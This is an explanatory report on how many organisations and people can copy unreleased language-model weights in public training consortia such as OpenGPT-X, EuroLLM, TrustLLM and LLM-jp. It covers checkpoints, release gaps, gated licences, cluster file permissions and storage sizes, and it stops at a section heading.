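# Who holds the weights before release in multi-partner AI training consortia

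## What is a training consortium, and why does the number of weight holders matter?

A training consortium is a group of organisations that build an AI model together. Its members are usually universities, research institutes, supercomputing centres and companies, and they may be bound by a formal contract or only a loose membership. Consortia have produced several public language models (programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next) in Europe and Japan. A company that trains a model alone decides who may handle the resulting weights, but in a consortium several organisations may be able to copy them before the public can, and outsiders often cannot tell which ones.

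According to *Multilingual and Open Source*, the Fraunhofer IAIS press release announcing Teuken-7B, the German project OpenGPT-X began in 2022 with about €14 million from the federal economics ministry and built the model for all 24 official EU languages. EuroLLM brings together universities and companies from Portugal, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands to make open models for the same 24 languages, with support from the EU research programme Horizon Europe, the European Research Council and the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC. Linköping University in Sweden coordinates TrustLLM, which has about €7 million from Horizon Europe, according to its Icelandic partner Miðeind, to develop an open model that starts with the Germanic languages. OpenEuroLLM, led by Charles University in Prague, started in February 2025 with money from the EU's Digital Europe Programme to build a family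 of open multilingual models for business and public services. LLM-jp, based at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, develops open Japanese models on publicly supported computers, some of them provided through a programme of the economy ministry, METI.

### Weights, checkpoints and two kinds of model

The weights of a model are the numbers it has learned. Training adjusts them repeatedly so that the model's predictions fit the training text better, and when training stops, they are stored in one or more files. The largest EuroLLM model has 22.6 billion weights, according to its technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, they take up about 45 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick.

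Whoever has the weights file can run the model and alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, says a thief would also need only computing power to run the model, at a cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and knowledge of the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. For an open research project, the architecture is hardly an obstacle. EuroLLM's 22-billion-parameter model, for example, follows most of the design decisions of two smaller models that the team had already described in print.

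A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, sometimes with the extra data needed to resume. Teams save them because long runs can fail. LLM-jp's first large model, with 13 billion weights, took 26 days to train. The project's paper, *LLM-jp* (2024), reports that the run stopped several times and the team had to restart it by hand. Without checkpoints, the team would have had to start training from the beginning each time.

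Checkpoints also serve as starting points for experiments. In *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct*, Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of their model from a checkpoint at 2.85 trillion tokens up to 3 trillion, one on English educational text and one on the earlier data mixture. The educational text gave an average gain of 3% across languages and benchmarks. They had planned to stop at 3 trillion tokens, but after comparing three ways of continuing, they went on to 6 trillion. A project like this produces many weight files, and a late checkpoint may do much of what the finished model does. Protecting the weights before release therefore usually means protecting several files.

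Training has two main stages. Pre-training runs the model through enormous amounts of text and produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Post-training, which takes far less computing, turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests and usually has some safety training. EuroLLM's team pre-trained on about 4 trillion tokens, then tuned the model on about 10.6 million examples. The tuning data for LLM-jp's second model included 945 examples from a safety dataset.

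Someone who copies a base model therefore has no refusals to remove. The tuned version has some, but they may not last long, because according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a user who holds the weights can undo safety training by training the model further. Losing a tuned model is still different from losing a base model, but less so than the labels suggest.

### Why nobody can recall a copied file

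A company that offers its model only through a website can correct it, monitor its use, or switch it off. The company can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's disk. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, where most open models appear, can take a file down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats that as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal does little to stop a determined person once others have downloaded the file and posted it elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes the risks of released weights as spreading irreversibly across borders, and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

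Both documents mainly address deliberate publication, but the physical fact is the same for an accidental release or a theft. The cases differ in who made the decision and in whether the model had already gone through its safety tuning and testing.

RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two findings are consistent if a leak does not count as a theft. This distinction matters quite a lot for a consortium, because a single person who holds the file legitimately can leak it by passing it on.

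### Why public projects pool partners

Computing time is the most obvious reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading commercial models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and pre-training them uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenGPT-X had a total budget of €14 million. LLM-jp trained its first model on 96 graphics processors from mdx, a research cloud that eleven Japanese national organisations operate jointly.

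European projects likewise rely on large public machines. OpenGPT-X trained Teuken-7B on the JUWELS supercomputer at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a member of the consortium. EuroLLM used MareNostrum 5 at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which is not on EuroLLM's list of members. Whoever operates the machine that stores the weights may well be able to copy them, whether or not they have joined the project, so a membership list can omit organizations with access to the weights as well as include some without it.

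Language data is another reason, and for small languages perhaps the stronger one. Japanese made up just 0.11% of the dataset behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and LLM-jp gives this as a cause of such models' weaker Japanese. Even in Teuken-7B, designed for all the EU's languages, Maltese makes up only 0.09% of the training tokens. People who work on a language with few speakers tend to hold the good text in that language. TrustLLM has the University of the Faroe Islands as an outside collaborator to collect Faroese text and advise on linguistic questions.

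Training a language model also takes know-how. Ali and colleagues list the skills required: processing data at scale, building a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), pre-training efficiently on thousands of processors, instruction tuning, and evaluation. Few public institutions have all these skills in house. When LLM-jp started in May 2023, nobody in its model-building group had solid experience of pre-training a model with more than 10 billion weights on more than ten computing nodes. The members learned by trial and error, and they chose their training software partly because some of its developers had already joined the group.

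Funding rules also encourage consortia, at least in Europe. BayFOR's guide for applicants, *Participation in Horizon Europe*, explains that a collaborative project under the programme must include at least three independent institutions from three different countries. Most parts of the programme require a consortium, although some, including the European Research Council, will fund a single organisation, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Eligibility Essentials*. The three-institution rule can explain why a consortium exists, but it does little to explain why one is large. TrustLLM has well over the minimum number of partners, and OpenGPT-X and LLM-jp have national support to which the rule does not apply.

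Public funding comes with contracts that affect the weights. The funder signs a grant agreement with the organisations it pays, and the partners usually sign a separate consortium agreement on ownership, use, confidentiality and decisions. In EU research contracts, "access rights" means a partner's legal right to use another partner's results or prior knowledge. The term is easily confused with permission to open files on a computer. A partner with access rights may never receive the weights file, and engineers can work with the file every day without personally holding any such rights.

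### Who does what, and who needs the file

LLM-jp has published an unusually clear account of how work passes between its teams. A corpus group collected and filtered the text, built the tokenizer, and gave both to the model-building group in August 2023. The model-building group ran the pre-training, converted the checkpoints into a format suitable for tuning, and handed the model to a third group, which tuned and evaluated it. A separate infrastructure group handled the computing cluster. These groups drew their members from a project that had grown from about 30 researchers to more than 1,500 participants by June 2024.

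In the European projects, the work is divided more visibly by institution. AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, collects and processes data for TrustLLM and also trains the foundation models. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre works on making the training efficient, according to Helmholtz's *EU Project TrustLLM* (2024). In OpenEuroLLM, the Tübingen AI Center contributes to training and evaluation and leads the effort to build a user community, according to its *Open-Source Large Language Models for Transparent AI in Europe*.

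Only some of these tasks require access to the weights. People can gather and clean text without them. The training team must have them, and so must a tuning team, since tuning means changing the weights or adding to them. Evaluators need them only for some tests. For many tests, a team could send questions to a model running on another partner's machine and check the answers, but evaluators need the weights file for tests that examine the model's internals.

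A partner's role can also change during the project. TrustLLM had trained a model with 7.8 billion weights by April 2025. Its progress report, CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe*, also describes Icelandic and Faroese adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that each improve a model in one language. A language partner doesn't need the base model's weights to supply text, but it probably has them if it trains an adapter, because that normally requires the base model.

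A handover between teams does not always create a new copy of the weights. If the tuning team logs in to the cluster where the model was trained, the weights can stay there, although more people can now access them. If the team works on its own machines, the weights have to be copied to those machines.

### The claim and the doubts about it

In this report, a holder is a person or organisation able to copy the full weights. Unreleased weights are weights that the public cannot download, either because the project has not released them yet or because it is withholding them. A gated release gives the weights only to applicants who accept certain terms or receive individual approval. It falls between unreleased and fully public, because the general public still has no access but each successful applicant becomes a holder. Weight security means the measures that stop people from copying weights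 they should not have.

The concern about consortia is that each added holder is another place from which someone can steal or leak unreleased weights. Standard security advice is consistent with this concern. RAND urges developers to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems and to reduce the number of people authorised to reach them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts weights with research know-how, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. Weights are easier to protect because an organisation can gather them on secured servers. A consortium that sends copies to its partners loses some of that advantage.

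The advice needs adjustment here. RAND wrote for frontier developers, whose models match or exceed the best of their time. It did not settle how much protection any particular model needs, which depends partly on whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere. The makers of EuroLLM-22B compare it with models of similar size, far below the frontier. RAND also assumed files of up to several terabytes, and copying a 45-gigabyte file is much harder to notice than copying one that large.

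Public projects are becoming more ambitious, however. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source frontier model, according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The consortium plans a model with more than 400 billion weights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. That is roughly eighteen times as many as EuroLLM's largest model has.

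There are two main doubts about the claim. First, consortium members may never receive the files, so counting partners could greatly overstate the number of holders. Second, most of these models are meant for publication, and RAND itself points out that securing particular copies has no value after that.

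## Which weights stay unreleased, and for how long?

A project that promises an open model still withholds some weights, usually for weeks and sometimes permanently. Developers hold some only until release day. They withhold others because they consider them unsafe, or share them only under a restrictive licence. Training also produces failed runs and intermediate checkpoints, which a team can keep unpublished for years. These groups can overlap, since an intermediate checkpoint may also carry a restrictive licence.

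### Models awaiting release

LLM-jp offers the best dates for the gap between training and release. The 26-day training of its first model began around the end of August 2023, so it must have ended in late September. The project released the model three to four weeks later, on 20 October. The gap was shorter for its largest model, LLM-jp-3 172B, at eleven days. Oda (2025), in *LLM-jp-3 and beyond*, a lecture from inside the project, dates the end of training to 13 December 2024, and LLM-jp's *News* lists the release on 24 December. If 13 December was the end of pre-training, the team also tuned and tested the final instruction-following version in those eleven days. This is plausible, because it had already tuned two earlier versions of the same model.

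The European dates are much patchier. TU Dresden (2024), an OpenGPT-X partner, announced the public release of Teuken-7B on 26 November 2024. The paper by Ali and colleagues had first appeared in October, so the partners probably had a trained version some weeks before the public did. The European Open Source AI Index's *Teuken* entry dates the model to September 2024, which could mean the end of training or something else. The EuroLLM-22B team released its base and tuned models with a technical report in February 2026. *EuroLLM-22B* compares the model with an earlier preview version, so some form of it existed before then, but the report gives no date for the end of training.

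TrustLLM's 7.8B model, which had finished training on 2.3 trillion tokens by the end of April 2025, may have stayed unreleased far longer. The progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, does not mention a release, and there is no sign of a public download page. The project's funding period ended on 31 October 2026, according to GSI's *TrustLLM*, an entry in a German research repository. If TrustLLM never released the model, its weights had been private for at least nineteen months by early December 2026. A missing download page is weak evidence, though. The project may have published the weights under another name, or decided to publish only a successor.

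Counting from the end of training also understates how long insiders have weights worth taking. 鈴木 (2024), in *大規模言語モデルの事前学習*, a lecture on LLM-jp's pre-training, says the publicly funded computing period for the 172B model started on 15 April 2024. LLM-jp first released a version of the model on 17 September. People inside the project therefore had 172B weights that nobody else could download for up to five months, compared with eleven days at the end. The earliest weights were worth very little, since a model that has barely started training can do almost nothing.

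### Teuken's base model, held back for safety

Of these projects, OpenGPT-X made the clearest decision to withhold weights on safety grounds. It published two instruction-tuned models, the research and commercial versions of Teuken-7B v0.4, but withheld their base model. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's web page *OpenGPT-X*, base models are particularly prone to producing inappropriate, offensive or harmful content. Fraunhofer invited companies and others who wanted the base model to email, so that it could coordinate and support their use. The page doesn't give approval criteria or the number of recipients, so it is unclear how many outside firms, if any, hold the weights.

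The closing paragraph of the same page contradicts this by referring to "the release of Teuken 7B-base-v0.4". The statement that the base model was not published is more likely to be right, because the page gives a reason and a procedure with it, and the European Open Source AI Index lists only version 0.6 of the base weights as available.

The updated version of Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X* page now offers base version 0.6 for download under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. The page still carries the warning about harmful content, but Fraunhofer no longer treats it as a reason to withhold the model and doesn't explain why. The date of the change is unclear. The older page advertised webinars for May and June 2025, so Fraunhofer was probably still withholding the base model that spring, several months after the public release. Version 0.4 seems never to have been released.

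Teuken's licences also show that a model can be released even when its use is restricted. Fraunhofer tuned the research version partly on datasets whose terms exclude commercial use. It left those datasets out of the commercial version, which scores one to two per cent lower on benchmarks. Anyone can download both versions from Hugging Face, so the licences restrict how the weights may be used but do little to limit who has them.

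### LLM-jp-3 172B, from failed runs to a restricted release

The 172B model supplies cases of nearly everything else. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), which hosts LLM-jp, began with training runs that went wrong because of one badly chosen number. The training algorithm, AdamW, adjusts each weight by an amount proportional to

m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of recent gradients (signals of which way the weight should move, and how strongly), v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v keeps the adjustments at a useful size even when the gradients are small. If ε is too large, it swamps √v, and the model learns very slowly. LLM-jp had set ε to 0.00001, a value that Oda traces to the technical report for Meta's Llama 2. The right value was 0.00000001, a thousand times smaller, with which training went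 about three times faster. Other organisations had made the same mistake, and Oda describes the loss of computing time as huge.

NII published two of the failed models for research, warning in *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2* that they performed much worse than models it had already released. The announcement has no date, but NII's model card, *llm-jp-3-172b-alpha2*, lists the first preview of the corrected model, beta1, and not the second, beta2. The alphas therefore probably came out between the two betas, despite their names.

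| Version | Training tokens | Release | Who could download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta1 | 0.7 trillion | 17 September 2024 | Approved applicants |
| alpha1 (failed run) | 0.7 trillion | Probably between beta1 and beta2 | The public |
| alpha2 (failed run) | 1.4 trillion | Probably between beta1 and beta2 | The public |
| beta2 | 1.4 trillion | 15 November 2024 | Approved applicants |
| Final base model | 2.1 trillion | 24 December 2024 | Approved applicants |
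| Final instruction-tuned model | 2.1 trillion, plus tuning | 24 December 2024 | The public, with no approval step listed |

The final base model is available only to approved users, and NII forbids them to pass the weights on. LLM-jp's *Release*, the project's current list of models, marks it and both betas as requiring approval. The eleven-day wait therefore applies only to the tuned model. Most people still cannot download the base model, nearly two years after NII finished training it.

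The evidence is mixed on whether NII restricted the base model for safety, as Fraunhofer did with Teuken's. The final base model has no safety tuning, and NII restricted access to it more than to the tuned model. But NII released the alpha base models to everyone, although they have no safety tuning either, and it restricted even the tuned versions of the betas. According to Oda, LLM-jp had no written release policy in the 2024 financial year and settled each licence by discussion. The 172B model's special licence drew criticism, partly because the project had announced the model as open. In 2025 LLM-jp adopted a policy of using the permissive Apache 2.0 licence unless a restriction is necessary, but the older restrictions on the 172B base model have stayed in place.

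### The checkpoints in between

Hundreds of other checkpoints lie between the public versions. When NII announced beta1 in *Full-Scratch Learning of a Large Language Model with Approximately 172 billion Parameters*, it promised to release every checkpoint it had saved at 1,000-step intervals, up to step 100,000. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.) It repeated the plan for the finished model in *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters* (2024), extending it to the last step, number 292,812.

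The institute had saved more than that. 西田, 小田 and colleagues (2025) counted 373 saved checkpoints of the 172B model in *日本語大規模言語モデルの事前訓練過程における下流タスク性能の網羅的な分析*, a study of how the LLM-jp-3 models improved during training. The checkpoints were densest at the beginning and after step 275,000, when NII was saving one about every 250 steps. All eight models in the study had about 6,000 checkpoints in total.

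The study, which appeared in March 2025, was by researchers from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, the University of Tokyo and NII, and it evaluated checkpoints that the public could not download. Four of the smaller models were still entirely unreleased when the researchers wrote it. Some researchers could therefore at least run unpublished weights, but the study doesn't show whether any copies left NII's machines. NII later published the final versions of those four models, according to its *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and Instruct3*.

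LLM-jp apparently never published the intermediate 172B checkpoints, apart from the two betas. Its current release list links to checkpoints for some newer models but not for this one. The project may have posted the files somewhere without listing them, but more likely it has not yet kept its 2024 promise to release them.

A thief would not need the last checkpoint. Each training step used 1,728 passages of up to 4,096 tokens, or about 7.1 million tokens, so a checkpoint saved 1,000 steps before the end had been trained on more than 99.6% of the data. 西田 and colleagues found that the 172B model's average score on a set of Japanese-language tests levelled off at around 1 trillion tokens, less than halfway through training, and that its scores on some tasks fell slightly towards the end. NII's *LLM-jp-3 172B Terms of Use* reports a similar pattern on a similar set of tests, with averages of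 0.517 for beta1, 0.542 for beta2 and 0.543 for the final base model. By this measure, the last third of training added almost nothing. Other abilities may have kept improving, but these results offer little reason to guard the final base model more closely than a checkpoint from a month before.

Some projects routinely publish their checkpoints. OpenEuroLLM and its partner HPLT, which supplied the training text, released 38 reference models, most of them for different European languages, with checkpoints at every 1,000 steps (OpenEuroLLM, *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2*, 2025). Researchers can use them to follow how a model's ability in French or Hindi develops over 100 billion tokens. The models are small and built for comparison, and each took only about 3,000 processor-hours to train, so OpenEuroLLM risked little by releasing everything. It is not yet clear whether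 it will do the same with its main models.

LLM-jp has gone further with its fourth generation. The release list links to checkpoints for the 8B and 32B-A3B LLM-jp-4 base models, but not for the 33B. argo11 has also published checkpoints from an LLM-jp tuning experiment under a personal Hugging Face account, as *0399 Team Victory Full-Parameter SFT Checkpoint*. Nothing suggests that this upload was unauthorised, but it shows how easily one person with the files can make them public. *EuroLLM-22B* lists the finished base and tuned models, data and code as released, but no checkpoints. Any checkpoints the team kept from earlier phases of training are presumably still private.

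### "It will be open anyway"

A thief gains little by copying a finished model whose developers are about to publish both the base and tuned versions. Someone who had copied EuroLLM-22B three weeks before its release would have gained only three weeks of early access.

If the weights had been stolen before release, the developers would still have lost the chance to change their minds about publishing them. NII tested the tuned 172B model on 181 safety questions before releasing it, and went ahead although seven of the answers failed to meet its criteria. If the result had been much worse, NII could have postponed publication and tuned the model again, but it could not have done anything about a stolen copy.

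The argument is strongest for failed runs. NII gave away the alpha models, which were worse than models it had already published. For intermediate checkpoints, the argument depends on whether the finished base model is freely available. If it is, an older checkpoint mainly interests researchers. If access is gated, as with LLM-jp-3 172B, releasing a checkpoint from the second half of training would bypass the access restrictions about as well as releasing the final weights.

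When a project publishes only the tuned version of a model, a thief who takes the base model gets something the public can't download. This was true of Teuken after November 2024, but the advantage was small. Anyone could download the tuned model and train it further, which Fraunhofer encouraged, and further training can remove safety behaviour. Fraunhofer also warned that the tuned model itself could produce harmful content. Stealing the base model would have saved some work, but there was hardly any reason to steal it once version 0.6 was public.

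Memorised text is harder to judge. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, so a copy of the weights may carry personal information or licensed text. LLM-jp grades its text collections to deal with licensing, and according to Oda, one grade allows the project to train on a text but not to expose it outside LLM-jp. According to *llm-jp-4-8b-instruct*, a description of an LLM-jp-4 model hosted by the AI infrastructure company FriendliAI, licensing kept some of the training text out of the public release.

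Yet LLM-jp publishes the weights of that model. If any of the withheld text can be extracted from them, anyone who downloads them can extract it, and an earlier theft would only have exposed it sooner. Theft would do additional harm if a project found problematic text in its training data, such as private medical records, and retrained the model without it before release. A thief could then recover the records from the old checkpoints, but not from the published model. This isn't known to have happened in these consortia, but the possibility is a good reason to delete checkpoints that nobody needs.

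The objection fails most clearly for weights whose terms forbid redistribution, because those weights are not about to become open. People who downloaded a leaked copy of the 172B base model would not have agreed to its terms. The leak would probably do the public little harm, because the model is no better than LLM-jp-3 8x13B, which anyone can download without approval and which Oda called the project's best as of October 2025. The main loss would be NII's control over who uses the 172B model and how.

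TrustLLM's 7.8B model is a similar case if it has no release date. The "soon to be open" model may never be released, so a thief could have weights that the public never gets. But its progress report claims at most that it outperforms models like Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023.

In most of these cases, the loss is small because models at least as good are already freely available. That would not be true for a consortium that trained the best open model of its time, even if it planned to release the weights within the month.

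## How does a checkpoint get from the training machine to a partner?

A checkpoint is normally first saved on a computing centre's shared storage. LLM-jp trained its fourth-generation models on ABCI, a Japanese supercomputer for AI, using the training program Megatron-LM, according to *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara et al., 2026). Each computing node has its own fast disk, but the system deletes everything on it when a job ends, according to ABCI's user guide. Files that need to be kept have to go in one user's home directory or a group's directory.

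### Who can read the file on the training machine

The directory where a checkpoint is stored largely determines who can read it. At RIKEN R-CCS, another Japanese computing centre, only the user can open their home directory, while all members of a group can open the group area. NAISS, which provides supercomputing for Swedish researchers, also blocks other project members from opening a user's home directory by default.

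Home directories are a poor place for checkpoints because several people may need to restart a failed run and the space is often too small. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, limits home directories to 20 GB per user. It provides each project with a separate scratch area for temporary files, including checkpoints. Project members usually share their project storage on the EU-funded machines, according to ENCCS's *How to use the different types of storage on EuroHPC systems* (2025).

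This sharing works through UNIX groups, which are named lists of accounts. Every file has an owner and a group, with separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. According to Cenaero, the centre that documents the Belgian supercomputer Lucia, the project's UNIX group owns both its long-term and scratch directories there. Anyone the project adds to the group can normally open the shared files. The team can still restrict access to a folder inside the shared directory, and some systems allow finer divisions. In its earlier documentation, ABCI showed users how to split a group into subgroups that could only read, or only write, files in its cloud storage.

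A "project" in this sense is an allocation of computing time with a list of accounts, and the list doesn't have to match the consortium's membership. A doctoral student with an account may be able to read everything there, even if a partner organisation can't read anything because its staff have no accounts.

Administrators can usually read the files too, because the administrator account on a UNIX system overrides ordinary permissions. A rented cloud may have two sets of administrators. The customer's staff run the virtual machines, and the operator's staff control the hardware underneath. mdx, the cloud on which LLM-jp trained its first models, gives each customer isolated virtual machines, networks and storage. This separates customers from one another but doesn't necessarily keep out the operator.

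LLM-jp had its own administrators on mdx. In its instructions for the model-building group, LLM-jp tells members to switch to a shared account, llmjp0, with an administrator command before starting a training run. Anyone who could do this could read that run's files. Shared accounts also make it harder to tell later who copied a file.

### LLM-jp's handover between working groups

Before other teams can easily use a checkpoint, someone usually has to convert it. Megatron-LM saves checkpoints in its own layout, whereas most tools for tuning and testing are designed for the layout of Hugging Face's library. At LLM-jp, the model-building group does this conversion. The group chose the older GPT-2 architecture for its first model partly because the available conversion script supported nothing else, according to *LLM-jp*. EuroLLM's team pre-trained its model in Megatron-LM and tuned it in a different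 program, Axolotl, according to *EuroLLM-22B*. The team probably needed a similar conversion.

The instructions for the model-building group show how a 7B model is handed over. The training program saves the checkpoint in a folder under `/data/checkpoints_7b/`. A script then writes a converted copy under `/model/7B_HF/`, leaving the original in place. The tuning and evaluation scripts both load the model from this second folder, and the tuning script saves the tuned version beside it.

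The handover therefore creates one extra copy, on the same cluster. The tuning and evaluation teams then need only an account and the folder's name. According to NII's December 2024 list of working groups, a professor at Tohoku University led model building and a professor at the University of Tokyo led tuning and evaluation. A model could pass between the two groups without reaching either university's own machines. The instructions are general, though, and individual members may also have downloaded copies.

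NII pre-trained the 172B model on Google Cloud for about 0.4 trillion tokens, then used machines from the Japanese company SAKURA Internet for the rest of the 2.1 trillion. A checkpoint must therefore have moved from Google's servers to SAKURA's about a fifth of the way through. It is unclear whether NII then deleted the copies on Google's servers. NII also tuned the model on SAKURA's machines, so the finished base model did not have to move again.

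Evaluators also need access long before training ends. While the 172B model was still training, NVIDIA reported test results from its current checkpoint in an article. With LLM-jp-4, the team also trained new models from intermediate checkpoints. Liu and colleagues continued training the 8B model from its 3.8-trillion-token checkpoint in eight ways to compare mixtures of training text. They later continued another checkpoint in 16 ways and tuned each result. These experiments alone produced 40 more versions of the model, which would take up nearly 700 GB if the team kept one copy of each.

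Some experimental models may never become public. LLM-jp's rules for training data let the project use one category of text to train internal models but not models for release.

LLM-jp keeps track of its data by giving every experiment a number and requiring all of the experiment's data to go into a directory with that number, according to *Collaborative Development of Foundation Models at Japanese Academia* (Oda, 2025). The project kills jobs that don't have a number. Nakamura's public experiment log, *Taishi-nakamura's workspace*, gives the location of a checkpoint in a folder for experiment 0141, inside a shared directory, but an outsider can't open the file with the location alone. The numbers make it easier for the project to find and delete old checkpoints on the cluster, but they don't show what someone has copied elsewhere.

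### Copies outside the training machine

A hosting platform is a convenient way to send a model to people at other sites. LLM-jp's instructions include a script for uploading a converted model to its Hugging Face account, with a 7B model at training step 63,500 as the example. A Hugging Face repository can be public or private, and it is unclear which LLM-jp chose for that model. If a repository is private, people the owner has admitted can download the files, and Hugging Face stores a copy.

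The person uploading the model logs in with an access token, which works like a password. The login command saves the token in that person's home directory on the cluster. Anyone who can read the directory, including an administrator, could then use the token to download or replace files in the repository.

Downloading is even simpler. The code in utter-project's *Model Card for EuroLLM-22B*, the public page for EuroLLM's base model, loads the model by name in a single line. LLM-jp's tuning tool can load a model the same way. A team at another site that runs such code downloads the full weights to that site's disk, perhaps without anyone thinking of it as making a copy.

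A partner with accounts at two computing centres can also copy the file directly from one to the other, or to its own server. Some centres also run file-sharing services for people who have no account on the supercomputer. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, whose machine trained EuroLLM-22B, offers shared folders to its staff and invited outsiders, according to its *B2DROP Admin Guide*. The guide suggests using the folders for documents, datasets and joint writing, and there is no sign that EuroLLM's team used them for weights.

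Once the file is on a partner's server, that organisation's own rules determine who can read it. DeepSPIN, the research group whose GitHub account hosts EuroLLM's training code, appears to have let every user of its servers read its shared model folder, although only administrators could add to it. This arrangement is described in a copy of the group's wiki, deep-spin's *Shared space*. The wiki's example is a public model, for which such access makes sense, but every user could also read an unreleased model in the same folder, whether or not they worked on EuroLLM.

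### Five levels of involvement

"Having access" can mean quite different things along this path. Any count of the parties involved has to keep at least five levels apart.

| Level | What the person or organisation can do | Able to copy the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Take part in the project | Not through membership alone |
| Interface user | Send text to a model on someone else's machine and receive its answers | No |
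| Account holder | Read the weight files through a login to a cluster, server or repository | Yes |
| Organisation with its own copy | Store the files on machines it controls | Yes |
| Licensee | Download the files after accepting terms or receiving approval in a gated release | Yes |

LLM-jp had 2,500 participants by November 2025, according to slides from NII (2025), and anyone who agrees with its purpose can join.

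Account holders, including administrators, are people and shouldn't be added to a count of organisations. If ten researchers from one university log in to a remote cluster, there are ten account holders, but the university has no copy of its own until one of them downloads the file to a university server. By the same definition, the operator of the training machine has a copy even if it never joined the consortium, unless the customer has encrypted the files and withheld the key.

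When someone leaves the project, the consortium can close their account on the training cluster within minutes, which protects any files they have not already taken. If a partner has a copy on its own server, the consortium has to rely on the partner to remove that person's access.

Licensees, such as LLM-jp's approved users of the 172B base model, should be counted separately because the developers chose to give them the weights. They may have no other connection with the project, and their number can keep growing after training ends.

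### How much space the copies take

LLM-jp-4 and EuroLLM-22B both used bfloat16, a number format that takes up 16 bits, or two bytes. The size of a file with only the weights is therefore easy to estimate:

size in bytes ≈ 2 × number of weights

A 7B model takes up 14 GB, a 22B model 44 GB and a 172B model 344 GB. The formula also applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B uses about 3.8 billion weights per token, but a copy must include all 32.1 billion, or 64 GB.

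A checkpoint that can resume training is much larger. It also holds the two running averages that AdamW keeps for every weight, because restarting without them would disrupt the run. In a common arrangement, each average takes four bytes, and the program also keeps a more precise four-byte copy of the weight itself. Together with the two-byte version, that makes 14 bytes per weight:

2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14

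| What is stored | Weights only | With the data to resume training (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B checkpoint | 14 GB | 98 GB |
| One 22B checkpoint | 44 GB | 308 GB |
| One 172B checkpoint | 344 GB | 2.4 TB |
| 292 checkpoints of the 172B model | 100 TB | 703 TB |

Fourteen bytes per parameter may be too low for some systems. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026), a paper on a cluster run by SAKURA Internet, describes plans for a 70B model that would write "multi-terabyte checkpoints hourly". At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint would be just under 1 TB. If "multi-terabyte" means at least 2 TB, a 172B model's checkpoint would be about 5 TB at the same ratio. However, this was a planning figure and may have included some margin.

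The 292 checkpoints in the table are those that NII saved every 1,000 steps, not counting the final one. It is unclear how many also include the data needed to resume training. A team can save a lot of storage by keeping that data for only the latest few checkpoints.

Storage is hardly a problem for small models. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) lists 1,017 saved checkpoints for a model with 150 million weights. At two bytes per weight, the checkpoints would total about 305 GB, less than one copy of the 172B model.

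### Which partners can easily keep a copy

Almost any partner can store a finished model, since even a 172B model, at 344 GB, fits on an ordinary laptop drive. At one gigabit per second, a common office network speed, a 22B model takes about six minutes to transfer and a 172B model about 46 minutes.

Standard storage allocations at computing centres can be smaller than a laptop's drive. Projects on Sweden's new Arrhenius system get at least 250 GiB (about 268 GB), enough for several copies of a 22B model but not for one of the 172B model. At Kyushu University in Japan, the basic fee covers 1 TB per group, according to the university's *Storage and File manipulation*, so two copies of the 172B model would fit. Both centres let users apply for more, so these limits would be more likely to delay a partner than to stop it.

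The full training history is hard to store and transfer because of its size. An older version of LUMI's *Scratch Space* documentation gives a default limit of 50 TB per project, which would hold the weights of about half of the 292 checkpoints. The maximum of 500 TB would hold all of them, but not if each included the data for resuming training. Transferring all the weights at one gigabit per second would take more than nine days. Few partners are likely to have a complete second set, and it would be hard to make one without the computing centre noticing.

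For a single large model, the limit is computing power. To run the 172B model at full precision, a partner needs more than 344 GB of memory on its graphics processors, which means at least five with 80 GB each. Tuning requires even more. LLM-jp's tool lists 64 processors with 40 GB each for fully tuning a 13B model, although the file is only 26 GB. A small language institute could therefore store the 172B model but do little with it on its own machines. It has more reason to log in to the shared cluster, where its researchers would have accounts but the institute would not receive a copy.

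A partner can do much more on its own with a 7B model. LLM-jp's instructions show how to train an adapter for a 7B model on a single graphics processor and how to tune the whole model on a single node, so separate copies are probably more common for the small models than for the 172B.

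## How many parties have access in the European projects?

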